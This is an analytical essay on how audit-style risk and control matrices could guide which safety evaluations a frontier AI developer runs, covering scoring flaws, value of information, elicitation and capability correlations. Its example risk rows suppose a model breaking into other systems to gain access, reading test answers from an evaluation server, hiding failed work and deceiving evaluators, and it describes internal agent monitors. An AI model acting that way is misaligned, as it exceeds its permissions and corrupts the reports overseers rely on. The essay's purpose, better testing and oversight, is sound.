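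Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor works from the top down. She looks first at the financial statements as a whole and at controls that affect the entire company, such as the executives' review of monthly results. Then she picks out the significant accounts, those with a reasonable possibility of containing a material error, either alone or combined with errors elsewhere. She leaves out petty cash of $20,000 but keeps sales of $400 million, and asks how the sales figure could be wrong, such as by including sales that never happened. She then chooses which controls to test. If one company-wide control is precise enough to catch false sales, she can skip the other controls for that risk.

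A developer's board could similarly write down the outcomes it considers material, such as deaths, stolen weights or a model that staff can't shut down. The developer would then postpone rows that couldn't plausibly contribute to any of these. The invented developer has already classified ten of its risk issues as severe, and it would start with the six that lack adequate evidence.

Deciding what to test first is harder for a developer than for an auditor, partly because the auditor starts with a list of accounts that covers every dollar in the financial statements. Nobody has a complete list of possible harms. The auditor can also add up dollar amounts, but it isn't clear how to add the harm from a discriminatory answer to the harm from a stolen password. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers' frameworks mostly accept or reject risks one at a time. It leaves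 open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

### What is wrong with the scores

The numbers 1 to 5 only put the levels in order. Severity 4 is worse than severity 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of likelihood and severity has no clear meaning. For example, a risk with likelihood 5 and severity 1 scores 5, and a risk with likelihood 3 and severity 2 scores 6. Suppose the company relabels its five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps them in the same order. The first risk then scores 16 and the second scores 8, so their ranking reverses even though the risks are the same.

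Very different risks can also get the same score. In the invented table below, likelihood 5 means a yearly chance above 50%, 3 means 1–10%, and 2 means 0.1–1%. Severity 5 means damage above $1 billion, and 3 means $100,000 to $1 million.

| Risk | Yearly chance | Damage | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update takes the service offline | 60% | $500,000 | 5 × 3 = 15 | $300,000 |
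| A thief copies the model's weights | 2% | $5 billion | 3 × 5 = 15 | $100 million |
| Criminals use the model to shut down a power grid | 0.5% | $5 billion | 2 × 5 = 10 | $25 million |

The theft has the same score as the outage, although its expected loss is more than 300 times as large. The attack on the grid ranks below the outage, although its expected loss is about 80 times as large.

Cox (2008) analysed these faults mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. A risk matrix, unlike a risk and control matrix, is a table that converts ratings for likelihood and severity into a priority. Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing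 at random. AI risks seem to have roughly this pattern, since wrong answers occur every day and catastrophes rarely, if ever.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. Careful design can prevent some of these mistakes, and Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's theorem about when a matrix agrees with a quantitative ranking. But multiplying two numbers from 1 to 5 can produce only 14 different scores, so a company with 58 risk issues will always have ties.

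*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. A developer that ranks its tests by score uses the scores for both purposes.

### How an untested control avoids being tested

Ranking can also go wrong when controls haven't been tested. In the risk-based audits that Gomez and colleagues describe, auditors concentrate on the areas with the highest residual risk. Estimating that risk requires judging how well the controls work. If nobody has tested them, the judgement is a guess, and an optimistic guess lowers the estimated risk, which makes testing the controls seem unnecessary.

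In the invented developer's row on code that stops the logging, the owner rates the likelihood without controls as 4 and the severity as 5, so the inherent risk is 20. She believes that the two-person review reduces the likelihood to 1, which lowers the residual risk to 5. The company tests only rows with a residual risk of 10 or more, so nobody tests the review. A year later, she leaves the rating at 5 because nobody has reported an incident. But an incident would stop the logging, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence that the review works.

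Gomez and colleagues suggest using the ratings from earlier audits to estimate residual risk, which only helps with controls that somebody has already audited. Their sample plan partly avoids this problem by listing "untested capability" among the reasons to audit incident response, but their general rule doesn't require auditors to count a lack of testing as a reason to audit.

The PCAOB standard avoids circular reasoning. Auditors decide which accounts are significant from the inherent risk alone, as if there were no controls. When they audit the accounts, they must also assume that controls don't reduce the risk until they have evidence that the controls worked throughout the period in question. Finding no errors in the accounts doesn't count as proof that a control works, so they have to test the control directly.

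If the invented developer followed these rules, the logging row would go back to 20 and somebody would test the review. In the first year, many rows would have high ratings, so the auditors would have a lot to do. In later years, good results could justify lighter testing, although the PCAOB wants auditors to keep varying their tests so that nobody can predict them.

Capability evaluations can have the same problem. If the company assumes that its new model is bad at biology, the inherent risk looks low and nobody checks the assumption. Ignoring the controls doesn't help, because the assumption is about the model itself. A more useful PCAOB rule requires auditors to directly check some of the figures behind every part of the accounts where a material error is reasonably possible, however good the controls seem. Similarly, a developer could run at least a quick test in every dangerous domain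 on every new model, whatever the risk score.

### What a test is worth

A developer can also rank tests by how much each one would improve its decisions. A test's value of information is the expected loss from deciding without the test, minus the expected loss from deciding after seeing its result. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of this idea to Blackwell's work on comparing experiments, which Lindley, DeGroot, Howard and others later developed.

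Suppose, with invented figures, that the invented developer worries its model has two dangerous capabilities, A and B. For each, releasing the model with the capability and no safeguard would cost 100 (in millions of dollars, say). A fully effective safeguard costs 20 for each, whether or not the model has the capability. The probability that the model has the capability is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The risk scores are therefore 0.9 × 100 = 90 for A and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for B, so a ranking by score puts A far ahead.

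Without a test, the company would build the safeguard for A, because it costs 20 and the expected loss without it is 90. It would not build the safeguard for B, which also costs 20, because the expected loss there is only 10.

With a perfect test, the company would build each safeguard only if the model had the capability. For A, it would pay 20 with probability 0.9, so the test reduces the expected cost from 20 to 18 and is worth 2. For B, it would pay 20 with probability 0.1, so the test reduces the expected cost from 10 to 2 and is worth 8. B's test is worth four times as much as A's, even though B's risk score is a ninth of A's.

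Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test misses 30% of true cases but never gives a false alarm. For A, the probability of a negative result is 0.1 (the model lacks the capability) plus 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 (the test misses it), or 0.37 in total. After a negative result, the chance that the model has the capability is still 0.27 / 0.37 = 73%. Releasing it without a safeguard would have an expected cost of 73, so the company would still pay 20 for the safeguard. The test is worth nothing because the company would build the safeguard whatever the result.

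For B, the test finds the capability with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the company then pays 20, which adds 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 to the expected cost. The test misses the capability with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. After a negative result, the chance that the model has the capability is 0.03 / 0.93, about 3%, so the company releases it without the safeguard. The missed cases add 0.03 × 100 = 3. The expected cost is therefore 4.4 with the test and 10 without it, so the test is worth 5.6.

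| | Issue A | Issue B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the capability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Risk score | 90 | 10 |
| Expected cost without a test | 20 | 10 |
| Expected cost with a perfect test | 18 | 2 |
| Value of a perfect test | 2 | 8 |
| Expected cost with a test that misses 30% | 20 | 4.4 |
| Value of a test that misses 30% | 0 | 5.6 |

A test is most valuable when the company is most unsure what to do. Here that is at a probability of 20%, where the safeguard costs as much as the expected harm (0.2 × 100 = 20). A perfect test is worth 16 at that probability. The test that misses 30% is worth nothing once the probability is above about 45%.

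Issue A's safeguard may still need testing, because the earlier calculation assumed that it always works. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that it doesn't work at all, and that the company could avoid the harm by postponing the release at a cost of 50. If the company builds the safeguard and releases the model without testing it, the expected cost is 20 + (0.2 × 0.9 × 100) = 38. If it builds the safeguard and runs a perfect evaluation of it before release, it postpones only if the safeguard doesn't work, and the expected cost is 20 + (0.2 × 50) = 30. The safeguard evaluation is therefore worth 8, while a perfect capability evaluation for A is still worth only 2.

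*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies the same idea to companies that are considering trials of AI products. It treats the value of perfect information as an upper limit on a trial's worth, and also calculates the value of what the company could learn from that specific trial. In a shadow run, for instance, a company can observe a system's errors but learns nothing about the system's business value. The paper recommends against a trial that costs more than it is worth, unless the company names an independent reason to run it. Searching for unlisted risks would be such a reason for open-ended red teaming.

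### What developers would need to know

To do this calculation for a real model, a developer needs the probability that the model has the capability, the harm from missing it, the burden of the safeguard and the error rates of the test. Developers rarely have good figures for any of these except perhaps the burden of the safeguard, and even that should include the legitimate requests the safeguard would block.

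*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains why likelihood and severity are hard to estimate. Past data on rare, severe events, such as loss of control, are sparse or don't exist. Developers may have to ask experts for estimates, but researchers have not studied the limits of such estimates well enough for frontier AI. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a single figure. A risk may also consist of several interacting scenarios, so a single likelihood and severity may not describe it well.

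Better evaluations would solve only part of this, because a capability score isn't a probability of harm. *Open Problems* describes an approach that researchers have applied to nine cyber risk models. They break an attack into steps and estimate how often it would succeed without AI. Then they use benchmark results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes each step, and combine the estimates. The calculation for issues A and B leaves out most of this estimation and assumes that a missed capability causes a loss of 100.

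The test's error rate may be the hardest figure to find. To learn that a test misses 30% of true cases, evaluators need models known to have the capability, and there may be none for a new danger. *Open Problems* notes that evaluators may also give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. The real miss rate would then be higher than the evaluators think.

A developer can still do the calculation with ranges. If the probability is 0.8 to 0.95 for A and 0.05 to 0.2 for B, a perfect test is worth 1 to 4 for A and 4 to 16 for B. B's test is then worth at least as much as A's, wherever the true probabilities fall in those ranges. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) studies this kind of problem, in which a test's value also depends on the developer's rule for making decisions.

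The answer can change if the harm is catastrophic. Suppose missing capability B would cost 10,000 instead of 100. Without a test, the company would build the safeguard, because its cost of 20 is far less than the expected loss of 1,000. A perfect test would be worth 18, because it would usually show that the safeguard was unnecessary. The test that misses 30% would be worth nothing, because the company would build the safeguard even after a negative result. The remaining 3% chance of catastrophe would still have an expected cost of more than 300.

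### When a score is good enough

Ranking by score works well when the costs are the same for every issue and every probability is low enough that the company wouldn't build a safeguard without a test. Both methods then give the same order. In the example, a perfect test for an issue with a probability below 20% is worth 80% of the issue's risk score. Ranking by score gave the wrong order there because A's probability was above 20% and B's was below it.

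The chief risk officer can begin by setting aside the issues that are so likely or severe that she would want a safeguard whatever a capability evaluation found. For these, the evaluators test the safeguards. She can rank the capability evaluations for the remaining issues by each issue's probability times its damage, using rough percentages and amounts instead of levels from 1 to 5. She should move a test up the list if it would give information about several issues.

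A score is also good enough when one risk is far larger than another, or when the tests are so quick that the company will run them all anyway. The hypothetical developer doesn't need to spend a morning ranking 12 control tests that an auditor could finish within the week. The EU's Code of Practice allows risk scores and matrices as well as probability distributions, so developers will probably keep using scores and matrices. They can make these less misleading by showing likelihood and severity separately and marking every rating that depends on an untested control.

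### Cost, lead time and the release date

The most valuable test may take too long to be the best one to run. This table adds invented durations to the tests for issues A and B.

| Test | Value | Evaluator days | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick capability evaluation for B, which misses 30% | 5.6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Safeguard evaluation for A | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Thorough capability evaluation for B | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
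| Thorough capability evaluation for A | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |

With ten days available, the evaluators would gain more from running the quick test for B and the safeguard evaluation for A, which together are worth 13.6, than from running the thorough test for B, which is worth 8. If they later had another ten days, the thorough test for B would add only 2.4, because the quick test would already have provided 5.6 of the 8.

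*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, mainly describes the practices of the Forum's members in early 2025, including how long tests take. Comparing a new model with an earlier one on mostly automated benchmarks can take days. Testing whether a model can overcome a specific obstacle to an attack, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. The most realistic tests simulate much of an attack, for instance by having novices attempt the steps with and without the model. These are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every release. The durations show how much time companies have allowed for testing, which may be less than a dangerous model needs.

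The order also depends on whether a test is due before internal use or before public release. The Forum's report places tests for misuse by people with few resources closer to public release, and recommends earlier attention to models that might act autonomously, deceive their evaluators or have capabilities that a sophisticated thief would want. At the invented developer, a propensity evaluation worth 5 that is due before staff get access should therefore come before a capability evaluation worth 8 that isn't due until public release. Large jumps in capability also call for earlier and more thorough testing.

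Some developers put strong safeguards in place first and continue testing during a limited release. This makes sense for an issue like A, where the company would want the safeguard anyway. The Forum's report adds that a deployment the company can change quickly leaves time to gather evidence, but mainly for risks that grow gradually. Withdrawing a model wouldn't undo a sudden, severe harm.

Control tests can often start before the model exists. Gomez and colleagues estimate that audits of governance cost less, cause less delay and stay valid longer than audits of models. They report that major models come out roughly every 110 days. An auditor working alone on one of their 100-day audits would need 20 working weeks, or about 140 calendar days, so the next model would probably arrive before she finished. The invented developer could test its contractor accounts and incident response between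 releases, and keep the weeks before a release for testing the model. The PCAOB considers evidence stronger when auditors collect it closer to the date it covers, so someone should check shortly before the release that those controls haven't changed.

Evaluators also have to choose tasks within each test. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compared ways of choosing a subset of tasks from ten benchmarks for AI agents. The best methods for estimating an agent's overall success rate differed from those for finding failures early, so evaluators need to know which they want. According to the paper, two selections with the same number of tasks can also have different costs.

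*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) chooses trials one at a time as results come in. It gives each scenario a fixed rating before testing for how bad a failure would be, and updates the estimated chance of failure after each trial. It picks the next trial by Thompson sampling, which draws a random failure rate for each scenario from the range that the evidence so far makes plausible. Scenarios with little evidence can therefore still be chosen, and those with more serious potential failures get more trials. The method helps most when the testing budget is tight. The paper cautions that a scenario with few trials is "unexamined" and shouldn't count as verified safe. The invented developer should likewise leave a row marked as uncovered if its test wasn't selected to run before the release.

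## Whether capabilities can be assigned to stable processes

The matrix is useful for choosing tests only if the developer's processes stay roughly the same, somebody can list what the model can do, and each capability on that list belongs to particular processes. An auditor can usually make similar assumptions about a payments clerk. The clerk will enter invoices next month much as he did last month, his permissions show what he could do wrong, and those permissions cover only the payment system. The assumptions are much less safe for a general-purpose model, although some parts of a developer's matrix fit them well.

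### How quickly evidence goes out of date

Gomez and colleagues rate how fast audit findings lose their value in each of their three layers of control:

| What the auditor examines | How fast findings go out of date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Fast | People find new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and model designs change |
| The systems around the model | At a medium rate | Logging, access controls and monitoring change more slowly than models |
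| The company's decisions | Slowly | Committees and the authority to stop a release seldom change |

The researchers based these ratings on judgement, not on measurements of how long real findings lasted. The order is plausible, though, and it leads Gomez and colleagues to consider yearly audits suitable for governance and stable systems, and to recommend more frequent ones mainly for models and the fastest-changing systems. At the invented developer, a check that the chief risk officer signed every release might stay valid for a year, but a test of the classifier could be out of date within weeks.

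The rating for governance may be too optimistic. A rule that two people must approve each change can stay in the policy for years while the company doubles in size and both approvers are replaced, so earlier evidence that people follow the rule may no longer apply.

A risk can also change without any change inside the company. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which reported in August 2025 that people were closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign carried out mostly by AI. A matrix row on cyberattacks could have kept the same process, owner and control over those three months, but the inherent risk would have needed a new rating.

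### When models do the developer's work

A process can also keep its owner, input and output while AI takes over more of the work. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the index uses the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without any human). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

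Suppose people at the invented developer used to write the example answers for post-training, and now a model writes most of them while people check a sample. The matrix still lists the same process, but its risk issues have changed. A model could repeat the same mistake in thousands of answers and pass it on to its successor, while a contractor's mistakes might be scattered. The row on raters who reward reports that look complete would also need a new cause if a model took over the rating.

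Processes that used to fail separately can now fail together. If the same model filters the training data, writes the training code and grades the evaluations, a single flaw in that model affects three processes, each with a different owner. Each owner might not see the problems in the other two.

Controls change as well. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 reached a person. A matrix that lists "staff review alerts" as the control would describe only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

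Outsiders have reason to treat the 26% with some caution, because Anthropic calculated it from its own records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

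METR has since made a partial check, spending 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own index of benchmarks. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

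METR also concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, so the public can't check most of METR's findings.

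If the estimate is about right, a yearly audit at Anthropic now has to cover as much change in the models as an audit every two years did before. The company still has data, training and release processes, and people who own them. A list of 12 processes could therefore last for several releases, but the risk issues under each process probably won't.

### Can anyone list what a model can do?

Risk management normally starts with what a product is for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, where this is a reasonable place to start. A frontier model's capabilities depend on the instructions people give it and the tools and other software they connect to it.

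Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for the work of getting a model's best performance. They might rewrite the instructions, allow more attempts, or give the model a way to keep notes. How much this matters is clear from the results that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the games with two different harnesses. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its task.)

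The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of about $19,000.

The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. An evaluation team could therefore run a model at maximum reasoning effort and still badly underestimate its capabilities.

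ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. For a developer deciding whether a capability is dangerous, the adapter's result is usually the important one, since customers and attackers won't restrict themselves to a neutral harness.

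A model may also make its own tools. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game, it first wrote a program for navigation, then added one for combat and another for predicting the movements of patrols. A list of the tools available to Astra at the start of the game would not have included these programs.

Suppose the invented developer's model solves 24% of the virologists' problems when it answers each question directly and 41% when it can search papers and keep notes. Only the second result is above the company's 30% threshold for requiring a biology classifier. It would therefore be better to record the first result in a list of capabilities as "solved 24% with no tools and one attempt per problem" than as "can't solve virology problems", because readers could then see what hasn't been tried.

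### Jumps from one release to the next

Even a list that was accurate for the last model may be of little use for the next one. On the same Standard harness, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored in the adapter. That comparison gives a gain of 92 points, 37 of which come from changing the harness.

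ARC Prize, which designed the test, had predicted that even a model that solved the games would need more moves than people did. But in the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. If specialists can be wrong about the next model's performance on their own test, a process owner who fills in a matrix months ahead is unlikely to do better.

These games don't measure a dangerous capability. ARC Prize describes them as closed and predictable, without the complexity of the real world, so a 55-point gain on them doesn't mean that a model's ability to hack rose by a similar amount. The programmer Simon Willison quotes security results that OpenAI reported for its own models. These did rise between the same two models, but by less. On the ExploitBench test, Sol scored 78.5% and Astra scored 100%. On ExploitGym, the score rose from 30.3% to 42.4%. Because Astra scored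 100% on ExploitBench, that test can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

### How a single skill reaches many rows

A clerk's permission to register suppliers matters mainly in the payment process. A model's skill at hacking could matter almost anywhere in an AI company. These four invented rows belong to four different processes, and all of them depend partly on how well the model can hack:

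| Process | Risk issue | What the hacking score helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| Serving and access | A criminal with no training uses the model to break into a company | Whether customers get the model without a cyber classifier |
| Storage of model weights | A thief with a stolen staff account asks the internal model to find a route to the weight files | How strictly to separate the weight files from other systems |
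| Internal deployment | The model cannot finish a task with the access it has, so it breaks into another system to get more | Which networks the model can reach |
| Capability evaluation | The model finds the answers on the test server, so its score is too high | Whether evaluators need a separate server |

The hacking score also reflects several abilities. To break into a computer, a model has to write code, plan, notice mistakes and keep going for a long time. Those skills also help with ordinary research and with hiding a failed task. When the research team makes its model more persistent at fixing software, the change may also affect rows that nobody would file under programming.

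Assigning each capability to one owner would therefore leave gaps. If the head of product is responsible for everything about hacking, she will probably think about customers. She has little reason to tell the head of security that the weight files need more protection.

### How closely test scores move together

A few tests might be enough for each new model if all capabilities improved together, but a developer would have to test every capability if each improved separately. Researchers have studied this by checking whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others.

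In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. (Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15.)

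Researchers use factor analysis and related methods to look for a few hidden dimensions that would explain most of the differences among many scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, including tests of professional work, and found that one dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported that one dimension accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from the website Artificial Analysis, so the second result is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

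The share differs in other data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one dimension captured 90% of the variation, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one dimension captured about half in a more varied set of benchmarks that included video and computer use.

Earlier studies didn't agree on the number of dimensions either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found three (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), and another that found a general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variation. Zhu cites a 2026 study that found eight. The number depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding when to stop adding dimensions. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, it also depends on whether the tests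 cover most of the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to achieve for people.

### Why the correlations may overstate the case

Much of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that a model from 2019 will score worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, and this raises the correlations. Zhu found that a model's release date accounted for about half the variation in the main dimension. After an adjustment for date, that dimension's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, a developer comparing its new model with a competitor's from the same month should expect weaker correlations than the published ones.

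Some abilities also depart from the general pattern. Epoch AI found a weak second dimension, and models that scored high on it did well at tasks that involve acting through software but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity in six areas, found that scores in those areas were still correlated after the researchers removed the part that reasoning ability could explain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of just 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, although it doesn't list this pair among those with enough data for robust results.

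A correlation that sounds strong may also be too weak for a decision about release. Suppose the invented developer predicts its model's virology score from its general score, with a correlation of 0.73. If virology scores typically vary by 15 points from model to model, the prediction will typically be wrong by about 10 points (15 × √(1 − 0.73²) ≈ 10). If the predicted score is 25%, the true score has nearly a one in three chance of being above the 30% threshold, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and treating the rank correlation as an ordinary one. The developer can use the prediction to decide whether to call in the virologists, but shouldn't rely on it to release the model.

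These studies also measure only capabilities. They provide no reason to think that a good score in mathematics predicts whether a model will hide failed work, or whether a classifier will stop an attack. The safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared ranked different models as safest. The developer therefore can't use a general score to predict the results of its propensity and safeguard evaluations, which make up eight of its 13 evaluations.

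### Two explanations for one pattern

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why capabilities improve together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, separate abilities improve together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look similar in either case.

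The matrix is much more useful in the contingent world, where the developer could often trace a new hacking skill to a specific piece of work. For example, if the head of post-training buys 10,000 exercises in finding software flaws, she knows which rows the evaluators should retest. In the deep world, nobody can say which process produced the skill, because it came with general progress.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic has concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics, where it had not invested similarly. It also notes that developers are buying large amounts of specialised training data, which they might do whether or not that explanation is correct. The evidence doesn't settle the question, so a developer would be wise to record what it trains its model for and to retest capabilities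 it didn't train.

### What a shared result saves, and what it can cost

The hypothetical developer can use one hacking evaluation for all four rows in the table above. Even if that evaluation takes two weeks, it takes much less time than running four separate ones.

But a mistake in the evaluation would affect the decisions on all four rows. Suppose the evaluation has a 10% chance of badly underestimating the model. The table below compares this with four separate tests that each have a 10% chance of the same error and fail independently.

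| | One shared test | Four independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rows with a wrong result | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one row is wrong | 10% | 34% |
| Chance that all four rows are wrong | 10% | 0.01% |

The average number of errors is the same, but with the shared test they all occur together. Because of one low score, the company might release the model without a cyber classifier, protect its weights too lightly, give it too much network access and test it on a badly isolated server. With separate tests, three high scores and one low one would at least make somebody suspicious.

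A wrong hacking result would also lower the coverage figures. If all four rows are among the seven model-tested rows that the developer counts as covered, coverage of the rows that need a model test would fall from 7 of 21 (33%) to 3 of 21 (14%). Plain coverage would fall from 29 of 58 (50%) to 25 of 58 (43%).

Real tests are rarely independent. If the same team runs all four with the same harness, poor elicitation could lower every score, and the developer would have paid for four tests with nearly the same flaw. A better option is to keep the shared test and add one check that differs from it where an error is most likely. For example, an outside firm could build its own harness and spend a week trying to beat the first team's score. If it succeeds by a wide margin, all four rows count as uncovered until the evaluators find out why.

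### Adapting the matrix to each new model

Defenders of the matrix can reply that it describes the organisation and was not meant to list everything a model can do. This reply works for much of the matrix, since 34 of the invented developer's 58 risk issues need only a control test.

The company can also revise the other 24 rows for each model. Auditing already works like this. Gomez and colleagues cite professional standards that require auditors to reassess risks at least once a year, and guidance that recommends a review every quarter. At the recent pace of releases, a quarterly review would take place about once per major model. (A company can also agree in advance on events that trigger an earlier review.)

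A revision of the matrix can only cover capabilities that somebody has noticed, so the hypothetical developer runs a quick set of general tests on each new model before its staff review the matrix. If the scores are close to the last model's, the staff first look at the rows affected by changes in training data, tools or access. If the scores jump, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the evaluators repeat all the capability evaluations.

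This shortcut can miss a specialised gain. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its general index, which is calculated from benchmark scores, despite being very capable in its field. A model with extra training in biology could look unremarkable on general tests, which is another reason to keep the quick test in each dangerous domain.

### Where the assumptions hold

A narrow product often satisfies all three assumptions. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies the hazard analysis method STPA to three very different AI systems. One, under development in the Netherlands, estimates how likely a premature baby is to develop a blood infection, and a doctor makes the final decision. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical formula, so it can't be prompted to do other tasks such as writing malware. Its developers can list what it does in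 one line and name the people who build, install and use it.

A narrow system can be very dangerous and still suit a matrix well. One such system, under development in Canada, adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes without a person approving each dose. A wrong dose could kill somebody, but the system's outputs are all doses of insulin, so a team can list the ways a dose could be too large, too small or too late.

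The third system generates pictures from text, and artists use it to plan videos. Its output is always a picture, but users can ask for a picture of almost anything, including a real person or a crime. Rismani and colleagues found that the basic steps of the analysis worked for all three systems, but had to adapt the steps for systems that are opaque, act on their own or produce complex outputs.

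Many commercial products fall between these cases, because a company has built something narrow on top of a general model. An insurer, for example, might offer a chatbot that answers questions about claims. The insurer can list the intended uses, which may not change for years. But a user who gets around the chatbot's instructions may be able to use the general model for something else, and the supplier may replace that model with a stronger one. The insurer can rely on its matrix if it gives the chatbot few tools, limits what it can access, and retests it whenever the supplier changes the model.

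| System | Do the processes stay the same? | Can people list the capabilities? | Do capabilities belong to particular processes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection warning for babies | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic insulin dosing | Mostly | Yes, though its doses adapt to the patient | Yes |
| Picture generator | Mostly | Only in broad categories | Partly |
| Insurer's chatbot with few tools | Yes, until the supplier changes the model | The intended uses, but not everything the model can do | For the intended uses |
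| General model that also works for its developer | The names and owners do, but the work changes quickly | Only what evaluators have tried, with the tools they used | Rarely |

For a system in the last row of the table, the developer needs a separate list of capabilities. The invented developer enters each capability once, as it already does with controls, along with the latest score, the date, the harness and the tools. It then links each risk issue to every capability the issue depends on. When the hacking score rises, the heads of security and product get the same notice, even though neither ran the test.

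## Harms that arise between processes

Four process owners can stay informed about the model through a shared hacking score, but they can't learn from it how their processes work together. A company can still release a dangerous model when every process does what its owner intends and every control passes its test.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has made this argument about accidents in general. *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) explains that traditional hazard analysis is based on reliability theory. Engineers look for parts that could fail and try to make them more reliable. Her own method is based on systems theory, which treats safety as a property of the whole system. In the lecture *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, she argues that engineers should set limits on how the system may behave and enforce them.

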